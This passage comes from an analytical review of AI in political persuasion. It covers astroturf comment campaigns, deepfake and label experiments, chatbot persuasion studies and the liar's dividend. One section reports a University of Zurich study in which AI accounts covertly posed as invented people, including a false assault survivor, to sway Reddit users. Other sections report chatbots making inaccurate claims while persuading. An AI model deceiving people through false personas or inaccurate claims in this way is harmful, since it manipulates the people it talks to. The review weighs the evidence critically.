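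The Los Angeles Times later used public records, which agency staff corroborated, to trace these messages to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant in Southern California, takes credit for the campaign in the newspaper's report, which Government Technology republished. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* describes the consultant who hired CiviClick as having industry ties. But when campaigners called for an investigation in February 2026, nobody had publicly established who funded the work.

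The serious allegation is that some messages carried the names of residents who had never agreed to them. Those messages would be deceptive about who sent them, even though their content might be an ordinary argument about appliances. Drafting a letter for someone else to send is not necessarily deceptive. Campaign groups have long given supporters a text to sign, and a resident who reads an AI-written letter and agrees to send it is expressing a real opinion.

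Agency staff checked this by contacting a small sample of the supposed senders. At least three said they had not written to the agency and did not know about the message, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Sierra Club, an environmental group, was campaigning against the board's decision, but it attributes the finding to the agency's own check.

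Three denials are enough to justify an investigation but not to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false. If staff had reached ten people chosen at random, three denials would point to roughly 6,000 false messages. If they had reached 300, the estimate would be about 200. People who don't answer make any estimate less certain, and someone who denies sending a message may have clicked "send" on a campaign page months earlier and forgotten.

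A better check would be to contact several hundred randomly chosen senders soon after the comments arrived, show each the exact message, and record how many could not be reached. CiviClick's logs might provide more evidence, if they record when and how each resident gave permission. The agency might not be able to obtain them, but a prosecutor could. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate. "Californians deserve to know who was behind it and whose interests they were serving," Senator Ben Allen said in the request, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

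It is also uncertain whether the messages changed the result. They didn't need to persuade many people, since one more vote for the rules would have produced a tie. But a large number of comments before the vote doesn't show that any board member changed sides because of them. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the decision, but only that AI "may have helped" to generate them. The evidence that AI may have helped is much better than the evidence that the emails swayed the vote.

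### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online arguments. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They did not tell the forum's users or moderators. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments.

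In some of the comments, the bots posed as invented people, including a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The invented details served as evidence in the arguments. A reader might reasonably give extra weight to what a survivor says about assault, or feel unable to question it.

The researchers read every comment before posting it to make sure, in their words, that "no harmful or unethical content was published", but they still posted the false survivor's comments. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, counts the review slightly in their favour. Its failure is also the most worrying detail for anyone who expects human approval to make such systems safe, as the US military's assurances imply it will.

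The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers emailed them, as planned, to disclose it. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was so important that "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. In late April 2025 the moderators told the forum's users, and called the experiment psychological manipulation.

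Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the company also said it was making "formal legal demands" against the researchers. The university had approved the study and stood by that decision, though Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning. The approval makes the experiment an act of the university and not only of the individual researchers.

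### Why the persuasion result is weak

Users of r/changemyview can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion. Their unpublished draft reportedly found that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. This result can't establish that AI argues three to six times better than people do.

The main problem is that the study compared AI-written answers with replies from ordinary users, who respond when they feel like it and many of whom write only a sentence or a joke. The researchers produced considered answers and could discard bad ones. A fair test would randomly assign similar posts to AI or to people who were trying equally hard. The false identities also make the results harder to interpret, because users may have awarded deltas for the invented experience rather than the reasoning. A human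 who lied about being a trauma counsellor might have done just as well.

A delta also records what one person said in public, shortly after reading a reply, on a forum whose users come to have their views challenged. It doesn't show that the change of mind lasted, or that the same comment would persuade a voter who hadn't asked for an argument. Some of the accounts awarding deltas could have been bots. Controlled persuasion studies can deal with most of these problems.

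The researchers' best defence of secrecy is that people who know they are talking to a machine may react differently, so a laboratory can't fully reproduce a real forum. That explains why they might withhold some information from users at first, but not why they told the moderators nothing for four months or presented the bots as survivors and counsellors. The team could have asked the moderators beforehand, recruited users who agreed to occasional undisclosed AI replies, and given the bots no biographies. Recruitment would have been slower and the sample less typical, but the experiment would have shown more clearly whether the arguments themselves changed anyone's mind.

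## Experiments on whether the content deceives and persuades

Someone who sees the fake James Talarico scrawling in a Bible might believe he really did it, might like him less, or might vote for Ken Paxton instead. These effects can occur separately. A viewer can know the scene is invented and still like Talarico less, while another who believes it may have already planned to vote for Paxton. Experiments provide good evidence on belief and attitudes, but most evidence on votes comes from asking people how they would vote.

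### Do viewers believe the fakes?

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make deepfakes of political scandals that never happened. They tested whether people believed the videos more than the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, more than 40% of a representative American sample believed the scandals, but headlines and audio recordings were about as convincing as video.

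A party that wants people to believe in an invented scandal may therefore need only a press release. This is uncertain, because the researchers made their fakes before today's video generators existed. Also, every participant in an experiment sees the material, whereas online a lifelike video might spread much further than a headline.

Cheaper fakes gave similar results. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 people. Some participants formed false memories of the invented scandals, but the videos were not consistently more effective than simple text.

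*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025) screened 2,004 papers, found 22 relevant ones, and concluded that the early evidence that deepfakes are especially powerful was inconclusive. It criticises many of the experiments for testing only deepfakes, without comparing them with text. If 40% of people believe a fake video and nobody saw the same claim in writing, the researcher can't tell whether presenting it as video made any difference.

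Some fakes confuse people more than they deceive them. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an early experiment in which participants watched a fake Barack Obama insult Donald Trump. Those who saw deceptively edited versions were no more likely to believe Obama had said it than those who saw the full video, which reveals the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure whether it was real. Viewers knew Obama well enough to sense that something was wrong, while most people who saw the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying didn't know her that well.

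### When viewers know the video is fake

Campaigns often defend realistic fakes by saying they are labeled. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested how much a warning reduces a fake's influence. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer apparently confess to eating meat.

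Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. A control group in the first two experiments saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out Carter's confession. The table shows the share of participants who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

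| Fake video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, first experiment | – | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Official, second experiment | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Influencer, third experiment | 87.5% | – | 56.0% | – |

The specific warning helped a lot, but about half of the participants who read it still relied on the video. Among participants who saw a warning and said they thought the video was fake, 45% to 54% still relied on it. These percentages are uncertain because most groups had fewer than 60 people.

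A more serious problem is that Carter exists only in the experiment. Participants may have answered as they would about a film character, who is guilty if he confesses on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. A voter judging a real candidate also has other information. Still, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of politicians with a similar result. Deepfakes reduced support for the candidates they targeted even when viewers suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

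The disclaimers in campaign ads probably have less effect than these warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky put their warnings before the video and explained that a deepfake can show people doing things they never did. A viewer could miss a small label like the one in the Republican Senate committee's Talarico video, or could take it to mean that AI generated the images but the events were real.

Viewers may also have to rely more on warnings as fakes improve. Among participants who recognised the fake after a specific warning, 20% to 43% mentioned the warning as a reason, while 62% to 80% mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Better generators will leave fewer defects to notice. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that labels don't help people look closer and spot the flaws for themselves, so a label may work only if viewers trust whoever issued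 it. Giving viewers further reasons for doubt may not help. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, researchers also tried to discredit the witness who appeared in a fake accusation, but this did not make the warning more effective.

Careless warnings can also damage trust in real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a genuine recording of the actor playing Carter, a general warning lowered their average rating of his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. When they falsely labelled the recording a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. These results support the idea of the liar's dividend and the fear among experts, reported in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026), that voters will start doubting what is real. However, the false label appeared to come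 from a social media platform, and people might be less willing to believe a politician who calls an embarrassing video fake.

### Attitudes after a fake and after a conversation

Watching a deepfake makes people think worse of its target, but according to WashU, Barari and colleagues found an effect similar to that of other fake news and negative campaign ads. A campaign that replaces an ordinary attack ad with a deepfake may save money on production without persuading many more people. The homemade fakes reduced stated intention to vote for the target by up to 20%, but that is the largest of several results from a fairly small sample, so it probably overstates the usual effect.

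Conversation with a chatbot seems to be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 AI models. The researchers told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

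Talking to GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10.5 points relative to the control group, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved it by about 7 points. One month after conversations with another model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The newer result deserves more weight here because its sample is large enough to reliably detect a difference of three or four points.

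Both teams found little benefit from tailoring arguments to the individual. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the model personal information added less than half a point on average. Training made a much bigger difference. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive and used it to choose from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A party or army could run such a system on its own computers, without an account that an AI company could suspend.

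Newer models may be even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. This is a much fairer comparison than the University of Zurich's on Reddit.

### Experiments with real candidates

People may hold firmer opinions about candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before three national elections. The participants were 2,306 Americans in 2024, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates.

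In the American experiment, according to Polskie Radio, the chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him on a 100-point scale. The chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. These shifts are about four times as large as those from video ads that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from ordinary ads. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

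The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that the shifts reached 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. They also reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Many voters probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump.

People may resist an argument from an open advocate, so it matters what participants knew about the chatbot. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, says they were aware that it would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write in their supplementary methods that they told American participants the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained in the debriefing that the AI had been instructed to persuade. If participants believed the initial description, the American results are a better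 guide to a covert chatbot than to one that introduces itself as part of a campaign.

### What a shift of 3.9 points means

The average shift doesn't measure how many people changed sides. For example, 100 Trump supporters might all start at 85 on a scale from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump), and their average might then fall by 3.9 points to 81.1. If everyone moved by the same amount, they would all still prefer Trump. But the average would also be 81.1 if 90 people didn't move and ten fell by 39 points to 46, just on Harris's side of the middle.

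Lin and colleagues therefore also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. Talking with the pro-Harris chatbot increased the share choosing her by 2.1 percentage points, and talking with the pro-Trump chatbot increased his share by 1.4 points.

The Wisconsin texting campaign for Chris Taylor held about 10,000 AI conversations. If each were as effective as the ones about Harris, the campaign would have gained about 200 votes, or about 70 if only a third of the effect lasted until the election. The real number could be higher, because voters know less about judicial candidates than about Harris and Trump, or lower, because people answering a text message may give it less attention than paid participants do.

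Rand told AFP that "roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched". In Canada, the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots was close to that, at 8.4 percentage points for voting for Mark Carney's Liberals and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives. Because people were randomly assigned to the chatbots, the gap is good evidence that the arguments had an effect. But it combines the support one chatbot won for a party with the support the other took away. The chatbot supporting Carney raised his party's share by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it. The one supporting Poilievre added 7.2 points to his, or only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. If both parties used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out.

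### Persuasion and accuracy

Facts also mattered in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Giving lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

But the models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. Across all conversations, 81% of 466,769 checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

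The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation is that a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones. If so, a campaign could remove the errors and lose little persuasive power, but it would have to check thousands of claims for every hundred conversations.

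Lin and colleagues' chatbots made false claims despite instructions to stick to facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate were less accurate. The researchers used another AI model to score accuracy, and its scores matched those of professional fact-checkers well in a separate test. A panel of Democrats and Republicans also agreed, on average, with all 80 ratings it reviewed.

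However, the scores measure bias as well as falsehood. One passage, mostly opinion, praised Harris's transparency and ethical leadership. The AI checker gave it 0 out of 100, calling it "subjective and heavily biased". A similar passage about Trump's integrity also scored zero. The difference between the two sides may still be real, but a low average score doesn't mean most of a chatbot's factual statements were false.

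### Propaganda and advertisements outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments used material that researchers had created, but Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, studied a real propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site started using generative AI, it produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, articles from after the change were about as persuasive as earlier ones.

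A government benefits if it can publish many more articles that are each as persuasive as before. But the comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect on each article's persuasiveness, because the site's topics changed at the same time. A better test would compare articles that people and AI wrote about the same events.

Advertising research suggests that AI can make an ad less effective. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a test in which Syracuse University professors and the research firm Ipsos had 3,000 American consumers assess ten AI-made ads and ten human-made ones. Only 25% of viewers could identify an AI ad with some confidence. Even so, the AI ads scored about 14% lower on short-term effectiveness and 17% lower on long-term value to the brand.

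The ads were for commercial brands, so the result may not apply to attack ads. A shampoo company wants viewers to enjoy the ad and remember the name, while a super PAC may be satisfied if viewers remember something bad about the opponent. AI did best in direct ads that presented a problem and a solution, and many political attacks are also direct.

### Did the 2026 ads change votes?

According to the headline of Javaid's report for NPR, published about three weeks after the midterms, AI ads did not sway voters. Talarico's victory in Texas can't show what effect the ads had, even if it seems to support the headline, because nobody knows how he would have done without them. Suppose he would have won by four points without the deepfakes but won by two with them. The ads would then have lost him votes without changing who won. They could instead have won him sympathy and increased his margin.

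Even across many races, election results don't reliably show whether AI ads hurt the candidates they target. Republican advertisers ran most of the known AI ads, and their party then suffered what NPR called "bruising" losses up and down the ballot, so many of the Democrats targeted would have won even if every AI ad had hurt them a little. Campaigns also tend to spend most on attacking opponents who might win, so the most deepfaked candidates are likely to be strong ones. A group that couldn't use AI would probably have bought an ordinary attack ad instead, so the useful comparison is between the two kinds of ad.

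Researchers could make that comparison by randomly choosing which areas receive the AI ad and which receive an ordinary ad making the same accusation. Ballots are secret, so they would have to compare local results or survey voters afterwards. They would also need a very large sample, because political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai's estimate. A simple survey would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in an evenly divided electorate. Detecting half a point would take four times as many. Surveying the same people before and after the ads would reduce these numbers, but participants would then know that researchers were studying their votes.

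The midterm results are therefore evidence only against very large effects. If deepfakes could move an electorate by 20 points, Talarico would almost certainly have lost. But an effect of half a point could have decided a close race without anyone noticing.

Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads and had much left to try. They may be right, but people who make ads for a living have a reason to blame inexperience rather than the method.

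Campaigns may have purposes besides winning votes when they use AI videos. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the AI videos promoting a mayoral candidate named Pratt appealed mainly to online influencers who already liked him, which can bring followers and donations but not necessarily local votes. A campaign that wanted national attention could count such a video as a success even if it lost the election.

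### Does it matter who posts the fake?

One reason to think an institution's standing makes its deception worse is that people may be more likely to believe a fake from a ministry than the same fake from a stranger. The experiments above don't establish this. Barari and colleagues compared video with text and audio. Clark and Lewandowsky varied the video and the warning, but not who posted the video. They propose testing whether a warning is more credible from a platform, a fact-checker, the police or a government. It would be just as useful to test whether the video's credibility depends on who publishes it.

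Researchers could randomly assign people to see the altered arrest photograph either as a White House post or as a post from an unknown account. They would ask everyone whether Levy Armstrong had cried and whether she seemed guilty, then tell them the truth. If more of the people who saw the White House post believed the picture, the White House's standing would have made the deception more effective.

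The president's supporters might trust the picture more because it came from the White House, while his opponents might trust it less. These reactions could cancel out and leave no average difference, even if the official post misled many more supporters. The researchers would therefore need to measure participants' trust in the White House beforehand and report results separately for those with high and low trust.

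## Surveys, interviews and experiments on whether deployers pay a price

A persuasive fake may still not be worth making if the backlash hurts its sponsor more than the fake helps. People who worked on American campaigns in 2024 worried about this. Experiments since then suggest that voters rarely punish a party for deceiving people with AI, but may punish a candidate who admits using AI.

### What campaign professionals feared in 2024

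*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), a November 2025 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, gives the best account of these worries. It draws on 20 interviews with political consultants, sellers of political AI tools, technology workers and others, ten held before the 2024 election and ten after. According to Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, the study found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly.

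Twenty interviews can show that the worry existed, but not how common it was. Some interviewees sold AI tools or worked for technology companies, so they may have been describing other people's motives. Campaigns also had other reasons to hold back. They had little time to learn the technology, and CDT (2025) credits AI companies' policies with helping to prevent harmful uses. OpenAI, for example, suspended chatbot versions of presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

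Researchers at New York University had a similar experience when they asked consultants for examples of AI content from the 2024 campaign. Few consultants sent any, and the researchers' archive had only 71 examples, most of them found by their own assistants. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) suggests that consultants may have kept quiet because voters dislike AI. But consultants could also have been too busy to help.

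Campaigns were less restrained in using AI in 2026 than in 2024, and known spending on AI ads rose from less than $50,000 to more than $137 million. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at CDT, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images was "a really normalizing force", because Trump leads the country and is so dominant in American culture. FiftyPlusOne likewise speculates that Trump's posts made Republican candidates feel freer to use AI.

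This explanation fits the party gap, since Republicans aired most of the AI ads and had the most reason to follow Trump's example. In June 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, posted an image that appeared to show James Talarico as a woman. A check with Google's Gemini showed that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the image. But video generators also became much better between the two elections, and Republican voters object to AI less, so the gap might have appeared without Trump's posts. Interviewing the same 20 people again and asking what had changed would test Linzer's view better.

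### What the public says

In a March 2026 Marist poll reported by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In May, a Siena University and New York Times poll found that 35% of registered voters considered AI "mostly bad" and 16% "mostly good". The share choosing "mostly bad" was 42% among Democrats and 27% among Republicans. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that only 10% of Americans thought AI was having a positive effect on society.

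These polls measure how people feel about AI, but not whether they would abandon a candidate who used it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) asked more specific questions. In April 2024 they described various campaign uses of AI to 1,199 Americans and asked whether each use worried them and whether it broke the norms of campaigning.

| Campaign use of AI | Worried by it | Called it a norm violation |
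|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfake promoting the candidate | 72% | 69% |
| Deepfake attacking an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Improving ads | 64% | 58% |
| Harmless deepfake | 56% | 57% |
| Writing text | 63% | 55% |
| Transcribing recordings | 54% | 53% |

Respondents disapproved of deception most, but more than half also said that transcribing recordings with AI broke a norm. Some were probably expressing a general dislike of AI. This makes the norm against deception weaker than the 68% suggests, because a campaign that annoys most people by using AI at all loses relatively little more by using it to deceive. Respondents objected as much to deepfakes that flattered as to those that attacked.

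News coverage may have influenced these answers. Jungherr and colleagues found that about 64% of 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections discussed deceptive uses, while only 9% discussed the use of AI in campaign operations or voter outreach. Campaigns that worried about press attention in 2024 were therefore right to expect it.

### Whether voters punish the party

Jungherr and colleagues then ran two experiments in June 2024 to find out whether disapproval reduced support for parties. In the first, with 1,985 Americans, some participants read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters. Others read about routine campaign work or voter outreach, and a control group read nothing. Reading about deception made people more worried and more likely to see a norm violation, but it did not significantly change their opinion of the parties or of how fair elections were.

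In the second experiment, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents read about deceptive AI use by either Democratic or Republican candidates, or read nothing. Neither party became significantly less popular with its supporters, its opponents or independents, even though partisans who read about their own side's deception were more likely to say that their party had broken a norm. Equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a given size, ruled out any substantial change in the parties' popularity.

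This is good evidence that a party's reputation can survive a short report of deception. It's weaker evidence about candidates, because participants read about candidates' actions but rated the parties. Someone might think no less of the Republican Party after reading about a deceptive Republican candidate but still refuse to vote for that candidate. Participants also read only short descriptions, while a real scandal can involve the video itself and weeks of coverage. The United States is unusually polarised, so voters elsewhere may be more willing to punish their own party.

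Reading about deception had a much stronger effect on support for halting AI. In the first experiment, 38% of people who read about it wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group. In the second, Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party was to blame. A campaign that deceives voters may therefore get all the benefit of its ad, while any stricter rules that result would also restrict AI companies and honest campaigns. But public concern may not lead to stricter rules. Jungherr and colleagues point out that strong concern about guns has often failed to produce new laws.

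The response to the Citizens for Sanity ads against Talarico fits these results. Some critics were on the political right, including Frank DeVito of the Napa Legal Institute, who told Common Dreams that Talarico was "awful" but that making a video of an opponent doing something he hadn't done was "not good". On June 22, Tuquero found most of the ads still on the group's X profile. The ads had also appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times. Criticism sometimes has an effect, as when Andrew Cuomo's campaign deleted its AI video about Zohran Mamdani. But a group that isn't on the ballot has less reason to care about criticism.

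Armies and foreign ministries have even less to fear from punishment by voters, because the people they deceive often can't vote in their country.

### The cost of an honest label

Unlike Jungherr and colleagues, an NYU study found a penalty. Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the study, described its design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched two ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* gives the number of participants as about 1,000. Each ad had either no label or the label that Michigan or Florida requires. Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means", while Florida's says that its makers used generative AI "in whole or in part".

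Viewers thought less of a candidate whose ad carried a label, but only if the candidate belonged to their own party or had no stated party. Brennen's explanation is that viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that the ratings had little room to fall. Losing goodwill among supporters can still matter, since campaigns use many ads to raise money and turn out their own voters.

The result for attack ads surprised the researchers. Without a label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. A label significantly lowered their opinion of the attacker but did not change their opinion of the target.

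The two studies may be consistent with each other. Voters have known the Democratic and Republican parties for years, while the label was one of the few things NYU's participants knew about an invented candidate. Brennen also called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers did not notice the labels. The penalty might be larger for a more noticeable label, or smaller for a famous candidate.

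Even a small penalty for labeling AI content can discourage candidates from doing it. Brennen gave no effect sizes in the interview, so suppose that a label lowers trust in a candidate by one point on a 100-point scale, while getting caught hiding AI use lowers it by five. A candidate who stays silent then loses, on average, five points multiplied by the chance of getting caught, which is less than the one point lost by disclosing whenever that chance is below 20%. At a 10% chance, the average loss is half a point. If exposure does as little damage as Jungherr and colleagues' results suggest, silence may be better even when exposure is likely.

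Viewers can also penalize ads that deceive nobody. The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation tested disclaimers on ads made with and without AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that disclaimers made viewers more suspicious of an ad's message, even if the ad contained no AI. Consultants have an interest in this result because many of them would rather not put disclaimers on their ads, but it is consistent with the NYU study.

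AI labels don't always hurt the deployer. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found in an experiment with 1,601 Americans that policy messages were as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Readers can accept a policy argument regardless of who wrote it, whereas an attack ad depends partly on their trust in the accuser.

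Two studies of commercial ads, neither of which measured trust in politicians, disagree on whether disclosing AI use hurts an ad. TV Technology's *Study* describes a test with 900 Americans in which none of four kinds of label hurt an ad's performance. Mobilocard's company blog post *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at NYU Stern and Emory in which AI ads got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but disclosure cut clicks by 31.5%.

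Campaigns have at least had a chance to learn about the penalty, because the consultants' association told its members about NYU's "backfire effect" in an October 2024 newsletter (AAPC 2024). A 2026 Anchor Change survey of campaign professionals found that they disclosed AI use less than voters wanted. This finding is consistent with the low disclosure rate of the 2026 ads, but it doesn't prove that fear of the penalty caused the low rate.

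One way to remove the advantage of staying silent about AI use is to make exposure more likely or more damaging. Requiring a label on every use of AI might also reduce the stigma, and NYU's participants preferred this to labelling only deceptive uses. But if every ad with an AI-generated background carries a label, voters can't use it to identify the ads that show people saying things they never said.

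### The liar's dividend

Politicians may also escape the consequences of real misconduct by claiming that the evidence is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed some of them an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation.

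The experiments tested two versions of the false claim. One argued that it is hard to know what is true, and the other accused the politician's opponents of an attack. Both versions increased support for the politician when the scandal appeared as text. In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed misinformation. Across four experiments, the claims raised support by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more supportive.

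Politicians may not need the word "misinformation" to gain support. A separate experiment compared the first version of the misinformation claim with an apology and a plain denial. The claim won more support than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over the denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so part of this benefit predates AI.

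Video was much harder to dismiss. Neither version of the claim helped in February 2021. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, arguing that nobody can know what is true failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The result might have changed because the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. It might also have changed because the second experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when people may have felt more loyal to their party.

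Both video experiments are now old. In 2022 most people had rarely seen a convincing AI video, but by 2026 such videos were appearing in television ads. Viewers today have better reason to believe a politician who says a recording is fake, so the failure of most such claims in these experiments is weak evidence that they would fail now. Repeating the experiments with current viewers would be simple and very useful.

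A false claim can also be useful without convincing many people. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court may help the defence by claiming that someone cloned the voice giving an unlawful order, even if the judges eventually reject the claim. Prosecutors might, for example, have to spend months proving that a genuine recording is genuine.

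### Do official fakes make denial easier?

Critics of the White House's altered arrest photograph think that official fakes make this problem worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that misinformation experts fear such images sow distrust. Nate Persily of Stanford, discussing AI campaign ads in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), argued more broadly that Americans increasingly doubt that elite institutions can separate fact from falsehood for them, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". These are arguments rather than measurements, and Schiff and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question because they did not vary whether participants had seen a government publish fakes.

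Whether deployers end up worse off is unclear, because official fakes could make politicians' false denials more believable. Suppose people assume that 5% of damaging videos of politicians are fake, and that politicians deny all of the fake videos and half of the real ones. A denial then raises the chance that a video is fake from 5% to about 10%. If official fakes lead people to assume that 20% of such videos are fake, a denial raises the chance from 20% to 33%, so politicians gain more by lying.

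But a government that keeps posting fakes may also lose credibility when it calls other videos fake. If people come to expect officials to call every damaging video fake, they learn nothing from an objection, and the chance stays at 20%. Viewers would be more doubtful about videos in general, but the denial would no longer help. The dividend might then go mainly to politicians who are still credible.

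Party loyalty could matter more than either effect. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording in which Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, supposedly discussed an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the recording seemed to do so because the accusation conflicted with their politics. The study covered one post, and people who comment aren't typical of everyone who sees it. Still, the findings suggest that many supporters would accept an official's denial whether or not the government had published fakes before.

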